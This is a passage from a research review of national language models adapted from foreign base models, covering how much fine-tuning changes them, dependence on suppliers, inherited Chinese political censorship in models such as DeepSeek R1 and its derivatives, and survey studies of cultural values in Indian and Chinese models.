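Jupiter-N and the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model both come from Nemotron 3 Super, so comparing them shows what light and heavy training do to nearly the same starting point. NVIDIA does not list Welsh as a language Nemotron supports, but the model already answered 56% of questions correctly on a 400-question Welsh knowledge test. Jupiter-N's adapter raised this to 61.25%. On an easier Welsh test the score rose from 54% to 72%, but that test has only 50 questions, so the gain is nine more correct answers.

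Little else about the model changed, except that it used the terminal better and scored somewhat higher on one test of following instructions. With reasoning switched on, its accuracy on school mathematics went from 93.6% to 94.0%. The share of harmful tasks it completed on a safety test fell only from 55.4% to 53.8%. These results fit well with the description of fine-tuning as a wrapper, or as the amplification of an existing skill. Drayson also tried to keep the old behaviour by using replies from the unmodified model for about 22% of the training examples. He included 2,000 examples about the model's name and maker, because fine-tuned models often identify themselves as the foreign base or as a model that wrote their training data.

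Sarvam-M falls between the two. Its score on MMLU in English fell from 88% to 87%, while its score on an Indian-language version rose from 64% to 79%. The English score shows that the model had much of the knowledge before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably made that knowledge easier to use in Indian languages. But Sarvam AI tested its model with a reasoning mode switched on, which may account for part of the improvement.

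Wrapping probably doesn't become replacement at a single number of tokens. The number depends on whether the foreign base already had the skill, and on the learning rate, which also determined how much fine-tuning damaged the small counting models. "Wrapping" is already a poor description of the larger SEA-LION model's Burmese skills, at a token ratio of 0.13%, though the model may still keep many of the foreign base's other abilities and dispositions.

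Developers have mostly measured the results with benchmarks, which provide little evidence about whether the added training wraps or replaces what the base model learned. NVIDIA has released both the base and tuned versions of Nemotron 3 Super, and AI Singapore and Drayson have released theirs, so researchers could get better evidence by running the same probes and activation swaps on all of them.

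A national model can also be less local than the amount of later training suggests. AI Singapore used distillation to train its models to imitate an NVIDIA model's word choices, then merged NVIDIA's weights back in. Drayson used replayed examples to teach Jupiter-N to keep writing like Nemotron. These are sensible ways to preserve skills, but they may also preserve the foreign model's opinions and refusals.

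### Local control and dependence on suppliers

Governments are split fairly evenly between adapting a model and training one from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 train from scratch, 19 build on an open-weight model and four do both. Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, Mistral's models for seven, Gemma for six and Qwen for five.

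The main argument for adapting a model is that it takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Continued pretraining of the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model took 32 GPUs about 187 hours, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours. Lu and colleagues put the from-scratch training of Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, at about 6 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip. The two models differ in design and the SEA-LION figure leaves out later tuning, but neither matters much when the gap is a thousandfold.

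Lu and colleagues, some of whom led work on SEA-LION or Apertus, do not recommend either route for every country. They explain that AI Singapore stopped training from scratch because better open models had become available under permissive licences and it could not legally gather enough data to keep up with the largest developers. Switzerland, by contrast, had a new public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips and wanted to show that developers could respect the rights of data owners. Drayson is more enthusiastic about adaptation and presents Jupiter-N as a template that any country could follow by substituting its own language and institutions.

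The Carnegie Endowment is more doubtful. In a paper finished in December 2024, it warned that adapting a much larger foreign model makes local developers dependent on established companies, at least at first. It added that these companies often don't disclose their training data, which exposes anyone who builds on their models to copyright claims. It also said that Southeast Asian models built on Qwen might inherit views filtered to suit the Chinese government, though Chinese-language data in any model could have a similar effect.

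Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) calls such inheritance "hidden dependencies" and includes the tokenizer and embedded cultural biases among them. It suggests that a model trained mainly on English may struggle with other languages no matter how sophisticated the fine-tuning is. AI Singapore's larger model kept NVIDIA's tokenizer unchanged, which supports the concern about tokenizers, but its Tamil score still rose from 21.8 to 56.4, which does not support the pessimism about fine-tuning. That gain is not evidence that the cultural biases are gone.

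Another concern is that suppliers may change their terms. In Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* (2026), David Lam, a former visiting fellow at a Singapore research institute, accepts that adaptation is the cost-effective choice. But he argues that Malaysia's ILMU, which its developers trained from scratch, offers the most sovereignty because no foreign supplier can disrupt it this way. Chavez also warned that the supply of open models might be tightening, citing Meta's decision not to release the weights of Muse Spark.

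This risk mainly affects future versions, because a country can keep running weights it has already downloaded as long as the licence allows. AI Singapore has also shown that a developer can change supplier, though it had to repeat its local training each time.

A model can still depend on foreign data after its developers change the base. The Institute of Science Tokyo's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) is built on a Google model but is also subject to Meta's licence, because its developers used Llama to write training data for coding. Even a country that trains a model from scratch could take on the same obligations, and some of the same biases, if it uses a foreign model to write its training data.

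## Political censorship in Chinese open models and their derivatives

The Carnegie Endowment has warned that models built on Qwen might inherit views filtered to suit the Chinese government. This is easier to check than most claims about inherited values, because outsiders know which subjects to ask about. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. A Japanese or Indian developer has little reason to teach a model the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, so if its model repeats that position, the behavior probably came from a Chinese base model or from training text that a Chinese model generated.

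### Refusals, scripts and omissions

A censored model may refuse to answer, or it may give a scripted reply that states the official position without addressing the question. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement. It replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it refused or gave a scripted reply.

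Censorship by omission is harder to spot than a refusal because the answer looks normal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers on 646 sensitive topics. Only 12 topics produced an error or an empty reply, but the paper found substantial evidence that final answers suppressed or replaced material from the reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government.

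Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, but the count can mislead. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals occurred only because the model didn't know the politician. A model may also be heavily censored without ever refusing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several models 16 accusatory or provocative questions about China, in Chinese. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

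| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest model would appear the least censored on a test that counted only refusals. All three models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, so they weren't writing propaganda about everything. The scores are rough because they come from few questions and one judge, and AI judges agreed with a human only 54% to 57% of the time on a related, more detailed classification.

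### Filters on a service and behaviour in the weights

A company can also censor outside the model, using a separate filter that blocks certain questions or answers on its website. Liu and colleagues point out that such a filter affects only the company's own service, while restrictions in the weights carry over to every copy and derivative. Tests of public chatbots can't distinguish filtering from restrictions in the weights. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, for example, put over 100 prompts on about 30 topics to Chinese chatbots and got vague or scripted answers regardless of language. Those results are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would get by downloading the weights.

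At least one model before R1 stayed censored in copies that people ran themselves, although Naseh and colleagues believed R1 was the first. Willison (2024), in *9th June 2024*, summarised a developer's tests of that earlier model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2. When the developer asked about Taiwan's political status, it replied that Taiwan had never been a country, but when the developer just asked it to talk about Taiwan, it described the island as self-governed since 1949.

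### Caution or censorship?

A very cautious model might refuse many political questions without favouring any government. To check for this, Liu and colleagues wrote each request in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused more when a request involved organising people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government, which matches earlier research on how China censors social media.

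Comparing overall refusal rates gave a much weaker result. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. Comparing a model with itself is therefore the better test, although it doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from pretraining, later tuning or a filter.

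*InfoOps Bench* (2026) ran a similar comparison on 19 models, using claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of the China-critical ones. For ten models, compliance fell by less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the benign ones.

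Small tests of this kind can give badly wrong results. Frank screened 46 models with eight questions about China and eight matched ones about the West, then repeated the screen with 32 of each. The apparent bias of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 88 points to 9, and that of Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74. In the larger screen, most models showed little or no bias. The strongest cases were mostly Chinese, but Amazon's Nova also showed a gap of 38 points.

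### What DeepSeek R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues took their list of sensitive subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. Many questions about China are also harmful, and most companies' models would refuse them. OpenAI's o3-mini had refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing set of 1,156. The researchers therefore removed any question that o3-mini, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts.

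R1 gave scripted answers to 97.3% of these questions and refused the other 2.7%. The set includes only questions that R1 censored, so it doesn't measure how often R1 censors questions about China in general. To measure that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at 67%.

R1 also censored most of the 10,030 prompts in translation: 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. A developer who builds on R1 can't assume that the censorship will disappear in another language, though it may be weaker there.

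DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the same prompts. These prompts were chosen because R1 censors them, which would make any other model look less censored by comparison, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, a difference this large suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own later training.

### Distilled models as a natural experiment

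DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. Four started from Qwen models and two from Llama models. The six share tuning data but have different bases, which is close to half of a crossed design. If the censorship came from the Chinese base models, the Qwen versions should censor more than the Llama versions, whereas all six should censor if it came from R1's text.

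Neither happened much. The four Qwen versions censored between 0.26% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts, and the two Llama versions 0.25% and 0.15%. In most of these cases, the model refused a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre after a little reasoning. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored examples may have slipped into the training data. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their study as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to its distilled models, but at these rates almost none of it transferred.

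These results don't show that the Qwen bases were free of censorship, however. All six rates were so close to zero that a difference between bases would have been hard to detect. The prompts were in English and selected for what R1 censors, which may differ from what Qwen censors, and the test counted scripts and refusals but not slanted or incomplete answers. The models also differ in size, and the larger Llama version started from a checkpoint that Meta had already tuned. Naseh and colleagues didn't run the original Qwen models on these prompts, so DeepSeek's training could have suppressed some censorship that was there before.

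Frank's results in Chinese look very different. Human reviewers found propaganda framing in 78% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which started from Qwen, and in 94% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B itself. The figure was 9% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and zero for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The 32 answers per model seem to come from 16 questions asked twice, so the effective sample is smaller than 32. The distilled model evidently had a slant that Naseh and colleagues' English test did not detect. It could have come from Qwen or from R1's text. Asking the Llama version the same questions in Chinese would help show which, but Frank didn't test it.

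Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used an automated search for subjects that models refuse to discuss and found more censorship in the larger Llama version too. The distilled model refused topics in every China-related category they listed, including Taiwan, protests and the Chinese political system, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from, answered in all of them.

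This is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.15%, but the two studies measured different things. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals, and a single refused topic could mark a whole category as refused, whereas Naseh and colleagues calculated a rate over a fixed set of questions. If the refusals are real, even if rare, they must have come from DeepSeek's training, since the original Llama model didn't refuse. That would mean a developer can add Chinese censorship to an American base model without using any Chinese weights.

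### How little training it takes

Naseh and colleagues tested this route by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixing in a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With 10 such replies, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the 10 replies were all the same refusal instead of scripts, it censored 98.5%. The model's mathematics and science scores hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the censorship. The censorship also spread to some other political subjects, and the model skipped its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions.

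Thirty examples in 1,030 is about 3% of the data, while Sarvam AI flagged about 0.5% of its data for political bias. Sarvam's data also covered far more subjects, so the same effect might not occur, but the company had good reason to replace the flagged examples.

The experiment started from a Qwen chat model, which may already have tended to give these answers. A model without that tendency might need more examples. The experiment still shows that a censored reply in a derivative is weak evidence about which stage of training caused it.

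### Features for national positions

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder to look for such differences inside the network. They compared Qwen3 8B with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found narrower features for the official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries.

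Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, while weakening it had no clear effect. Changing either this feature or the Chinese one had almost no effect when the researchers translated it into the other model. The Chinese feature appeared in all five versions of the crosscoder they trained, and the American one in four. An American base model can evidently carry a national slant too, although a feature that changes answers when strengthened may have little influence on ordinary answers.

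In a separate comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Chinese Communist Party feature in a model that DeepSeek had made from Qwen3 8B. The model may have inherited the feature from Qwen, or DeepSeek may have taught the behaviour afresh, since a few dozen of R1's replies may be enough. The study didn't compare the two Qwen-based models with each other, so it doesn't show that they have the same feature. All four models had been through post-training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Looking for the feature in the Qwen3 base model would be more informative.

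Most features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers looked for these political ones because of earlier work on censorship. Their experiments in which they changed the features are therefore better evidence than the crosscoder's labels.

### Added censorship and slanted pretraining text

Censorship added after pretraining fits the description of a wrapper, because the model retains the facts but has been trained to say something else. In Frank's tests, GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions about China, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused three of the 16 questions in Chinese. The model can't have lost the knowledge, because its English answers drew on it.

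Recognising a sensitive subject is not the same as censoring it. Frank's linear probes could tell questions about Chinese politics from other questions in every model, but they did just as well at telling food from technology, and even at learning randomly shuffled labels. A stricter test, with whole subjects held back from training, still gave 94% to 100% accuracy, including for Microsoft's model. Yi, the Chinese model that Bladon and Bent found to be an exception, also recognised the subjects but almost never refused to discuss them. (Frank left Yi out of his main results because of problems with the data.)

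A slant in the pretraining text would be a different problem. Waight and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, found state-controlled media in training data and showed that such text can make a model more favourable to the institutions and leaders the text promotes. Censorship can also leave gaps in what a model learns if deleted articles never reach the training data. A developer can't uncover facts the model never learned, and a favourable tone may affect answers on many subjects that nobody thinks to test.

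Censorship added by later tuning and bias learned in pretraining call for different remedies. A small amount of fine-tuning might undo a script about Taiwan, but correcting gaps and a general slant would probably require a lot of new text, perhaps through continued pretraining. The same model may have both problems. The scripts that Naseh and colleagues found look like added censorship, while the slanted Chinese answers that Frank found could come from either source. Bladon and Bent found that the base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral, which suggests that later tuning introduced the bias, but only for the disputes between countries that they tested.

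Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a removable filter on a neutral core. Removing censorship added by tuning therefore means training those weights again, which may have side effects.

### Retraining R1 to remove censorship

The best-known attempt to remove this censorship is R1 1776, Perplexity's version of R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, used them to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained R1 to give factual answers. Perplexity says on its model page, *R1 1776*, that it tested the result on more than 1,000 examples and that the model's reasoning was as good as the original's.

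Independent tests largely confirm that retraining removed the scripts and refusals. Naseh and colleagues found none when they ran all 10,030 of their prompts on R1 1776. They also compared its answers with those they had managed to get from the original R1, and GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of comparisons. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Pairwise comparisons by an AI judge don't measure how accurate either model is, but the result suggests that R1 already had the knowledge its scripts concealed, and that retraining made the model more willing to answer but no more reliable.

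Rager and colleagues found a more worrying problem in Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter version, which started from the Llama-based distilled model. At full precision, it discussed all the sensitive subjects in their comparison. Many operators quantize a model, or round its weights to fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. The 8-bit version, however, refused to discuss 10 groups of subjects that the full-precision version discussed, in both English and Chinese, and sometimes gave the same stock refusal as DeepSeek's model. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the 8-bit version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

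Yang and colleagues suspected that small, widespread disruptions might bring back masked behaviour. Rounding is one such disruption, and here it brought back the censorship without the further training used in the retraining experiments. The study covers a single model and didn't establish why this happened, but it gives developers good reason to test the exact version that the public will use.

### National models built on Chinese ones

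Perplexity set out to remove censorship, whereas most national developers are mainly trying to improve a model's command of a language, and their training may contain little about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, a study of the Japanese market, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some, but not all, Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies kept what they call "Chinese political correctness". This is the most direct evidence that censorship can survive a national developer's training, though they describe the study as an early assessment.

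Users may not know that a model has a Chinese base. The technology site KOCPC reported criticism of the Japanese company Rakuten, which received public subsidies to train Rakuten AI 3.0 but did not name DeepSeek, the model's base, in its press release. Auditors who don't know a model's origin may not think to test it on Chinese politics or in Chinese.

The language of the prompt affects how these models answer, but not consistently in one direction. Six of the eight models in Frank's comparison answered factually in English but refused or slanted their answers in Chinese. The 2024 tests of Qwen 2 found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, though some of the Chinese answers were nationalist lectures. When the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion threatens China's national security, the English answer followed the official line more closely than the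 Chinese and Danish ones, according to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*. A developer who tests a model only in the local language could miss refusals or slanted answers that appear in another.

AI Singapore's fourth SEA-LION release would allow a better test because it includes one model built on Gemma and another built on Qwen. Researchers could ask these two models and the original Gemma and Qwen models the same questions in Indonesian, English and Chinese, then score the answers for slant and omissions as well as refusals. If, of the two SEA-LION models, only the Qwen-based one gave answers that favored China, and they did so less than the original Qwen's, that would suggest local training had weakened an inherited bias without removing it. The comparison would still be imperfect because the Gemma-based model had about five times as much continued pretraining.

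## Surveys of values in national and regional models

Censorship tests check models for a few official positions that outsiders know in advance. A foreign base model could also influence how a national model answers ordinary moral and political questions that have no official answer, such as whether divorce is acceptable. Researchers study this by giving models the questionnaires that pollsters give to people and comparing the answers with national results.

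In *Fluent but Foreign*, first released in May 2025, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones, and matched four of the Indian models to the foreign models they were built on. They conclude that the Indian models align no better with Indian values or customs than the global ones do. Their evidence is fairly strong on customs but more mixed on opinions.

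### Placing a model on a cultural map

One of their tests uses the World Values Survey, which covers about 120 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of its questions to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (putting security first) to "self-expression" (putting personal freedom first). Together they form a map on which each country is a point.

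Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, set out the calculation. For each question q, they take a country's average answer, subtract the average for all countries and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised answer z_q. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums that capture the most variation, then supplies two sets of weights, w and u. The country's position is

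x = 1.81 Σ w_q z_q + 0.38 and y = 1.61 Σ u_q z_q − 0.01,

where the constants only stretch and shift the map to match the published one. A model's average answers go through the same formula, so the model has to answer all ten questions.

Agarwal and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times, with ten different sets of instructions, and compared the model's distance from India with that of the United States. When they asked in English without mentioning India, every Indian model was further from India than the United States is. Sarvam-M was closer than the United States under some other prompts, but the Mistral model it was built on was closer still. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6%.

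### Comparing answers with national opinion

The map reduces a population to a single point. For a finer comparison, Agarwal and colleagues took 94 international survey questions from the Pew Research Center that Indians and Americans answer differently, and calculated the probability a model assigns to each answer. One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country.

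| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |

The similarity of two sets of answers is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. With base-2 logarithms, this distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Sarvam-M's similarity is about 0.2 to Indian opinion and 0.6 to American opinion. The more precise difference, Indian minus American, is −0.36, so the model's answers are closer to American opinion.

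A difference of that size means more when the two countries are close together. The model's distances to the two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries, which is 0.52 here. Dividing the difference by this maximum gives a normalised score of about −0.7, on a scale from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). On average, Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the way towards the United States, more than its Mistral base did.

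A model can score well on this measure without having any opinions. A model that picked among the five answers at random would have a similarity of 0.86 to Indian opinion and 0.54 to American opinion on the question about military rule. Its normalised score would be about +0.6, so it would seem strongly Indian.

### Indian models and their foreign bases

The table compares each Indian model with the foreign model it was built on. The knowledge test had 46 multiple-choice questions on Indian customs. The etiquette test had 29 scenarios, such as passing the salt with the left hand. It named the country but didn't state that country's etiquette rule. Random guessing would score 25% on knowledge and 33% on etiquette.

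| Foreign model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian customs | Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |

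The four Indian models that were compared with foreign counterparts were all closer to Indian opinion than those counterparts were. The other two Indian models, Nanda and Krutrim-2, had similarity scores of 0.54 and 0.35. American opinion has an average similarity of 0.48 to Indian opinion on these questions, so four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than Americans were. The paper's claim that a US respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any of the Indian models is therefore true on the map but not on these questions.

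These gains may not reflect Indian values, though, because similarity to American opinion rose too. Airavata scored 0.58 or 0.59 for both countries with every prompt tested. A model that spreads its probability widely over the answers would score much the same. Measuring this spread in each model would show whether local training taught it Indian opinions or just made its probabilities more even.

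The knowledge and etiquette results are easier to interpret, and they are mostly unfavorable to the Indian models. Sarvam-M had the largest drop, from 61% to 35% on Indian etiquette, even though it gained 4 points on American etiquette. Even when the question stated the rule, Sarvam-M scored only 64% on the Indian scenarios, compared with 78% for Mistral's model, so at least part of the problem was in applying the rule.

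Some of the smaller changes mean little. Agarwal and colleagues asked each knowledge question 120 times and marked even the drop from 81% to 79% as statistically significant, but each of the 46 questions is worth about 2 points. Gajendra's 12-point loss amounts to five or six questions.

The comparison also isn't strictly before and after, because the researchers used the foreign developers' instruction-tuned models even where the Indian developers had started from the base model. They did this because base models answer such questions poorly. Sarvam-M and Mistral's chat model are then two different tunings of one base. Sarvam-M's lower score could mean that Indian training removed something, or that Mistral's tuning added something Sarvam-M never had.

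### Writing with an Indian model

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from Sarvam-M or OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unaided ones than essays written with GPT-4o were (an average similarity of 0.575 compared with 0.559).

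For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, and it suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told it the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, though its descriptions stayed generic. The model must have known of Indian foods and celebrities, so its usual suggestions reflect a disposition, not a lack of knowledge. The study can't show where that disposition came from, because it compared Sarvam-M with GPT-4o and not with the Mistral model Sarvam-M was built on.

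### American values in Chinese models

If a Western lean came mainly from a Western base model, models that Chinese companies trained themselves should not have it. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or the death penalty are justifiable. They standardised the ratings within each person and model, then measured how closely each model's pattern matched those of individual Chinese and American respondents.

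All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity was 0.30 lower to Chinese respondents than to Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only a little.

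A few topics account for much of the gap. Both the models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from statements about care, which the Chinese respondents did not rate above other concerns.

The moral questionnaire is the weaker evidence. Even the average Chinese answers matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese people, perhaps because Americans answered more alike. But Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned substantially further toward the Americans than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, but five of the models refused some of them and were left out of the main comparison.

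*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, points the same way. It asked five American and five Chinese models to answer a workplace values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models gave middling answers for nearly every country. The study therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country, so a model that always gave the global average would score 1. The United States scored highest, at 1.99, and the Chinese models imitated Americans better than the American models did. Germany was next at 1.13, and China scored 0.87.

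Other studies do find national differences. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes similar findings by Karinshak and colleagues, who analysed open-ended answers and thought that simple questions might miss such differences. These results are partly compatible with Haslett's. A Chinese model may be closer to Chinese values than an American model is, but still be closer overall to American values than to Chinese ones. It can also combine liberal views on divorce with a strong preference for China in disputes between countries, as Bladon and Bent found in Qwen.

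The choice of survey matters too. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, an American model, matched Chinese values more closely than it matched American or Arab values on a version of the same workplace survey.

Haslett's results show that a Western lean is poor evidence that a national model inherited something from a foreign base, because models with no American base also lean Western. The results don't rule out such inheritance.

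### How reliable the measurements are

Nguyen and Ahmad placed 12 models on the cultural map and checked whether their positions were stable. For each model and question, they measured how much the answer varied between repeated runs (σ_seed) and between 30 versions of the instructions (σ_prompt). They compared this noise with the spread of average answers across the 12 models (σ_culture):

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

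The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were nearly five units apart.

Two models had no position because they refused required questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. AceGPT 7B, which Saudi and Chinese developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused a question about national pride. If a refusal counted as the middle of the scale, AceGPT would be near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. Nguyen and Ahmad do not accept that placement as a real measurement. An earlier rewording of a question about God had also hidden some of AceGPT's refusals. Refusals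 are a serious problem for surveys of national models because the subjects that best separate cultures are often the ones that safety training teaches models to avoid.

This criticism weakens comparisons between individual models more than it weakens the general finding of a Western lean. The "signal" in the ratio is disagreement between models, not between countries. If every model gave the same Western answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio could be high, even though the lean would be obvious. All ten models with a position on the map were in its self-expressive half. But the finding that Mistral's model is closer to India than Sarvam-M is needs more caution, especially because Agarwal and colleagues had to adjust the instructions for some models to get usable answers.

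A model's stable answers to value questions may still be a poor guide to how it would handle a real problem. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed value questionnaires and then ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People ranked conformity above independence on questions of law and justice, but ranked independence far higher on personal life choices.

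That low figure is for individuals, and national averages may predict better. But averages hide variation within a culture. Yao and colleagues found that age, regional and other groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on their measure, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) questions whether there is a single Arab culture for models such as AceGPT to match.

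### Local training that changed values

Some targeted training has changed models' answers. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked a Polish model, Bielik 11B, and two foreign ones to answer the World Values Survey as 63 kinds of people from Poland, the United States and China. They then trained a low-rank adapter on the five kinds that each model imitated worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. Bielik's error fell by 16.8%, and the model improved on all five kinds.

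The training that produced this gain also made Bielik worse elsewhere. Bielik had been worst at imitating older Americans, and afterwards it was worst at imitating older Chinese people. The experiment trained the model to play particular people, which is different from changing what it says when nobody assigns it a role.

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) trained several models on Arab preference data and had another model grade their replies for cultural fit. Jais-adapted-7B, an Arabic model, improved its average score from 3.54 to 4.43 in Arabic and from 3.74 to 4.62 in English. Llama improved mainly in English, and no training method worked best for every model. The grades also cover general quality, so part of the gain may have little to do with values.

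Yao and colleagues analyzed an existing set of conversations in which users explained why they preferred one reply to another. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, users mentioned a match with their values in only 11.4% of explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7%. A country that collects ordinary preferences from its citizens may therefore make a model more helpful without making its values more local.

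### Four explanations for a Western lean

A national model could lean Western because of its foreign base model, a shortage of local text, its instruction data or the way researchers test it. Under each explanation, a different change would shift its answers.

| Explanation | Change that should shift the answers most |
|---|---|
| Inheritance from the foreign base | A different base, with the same later training |
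| Shortage of local text | More locally written text in pretraining |
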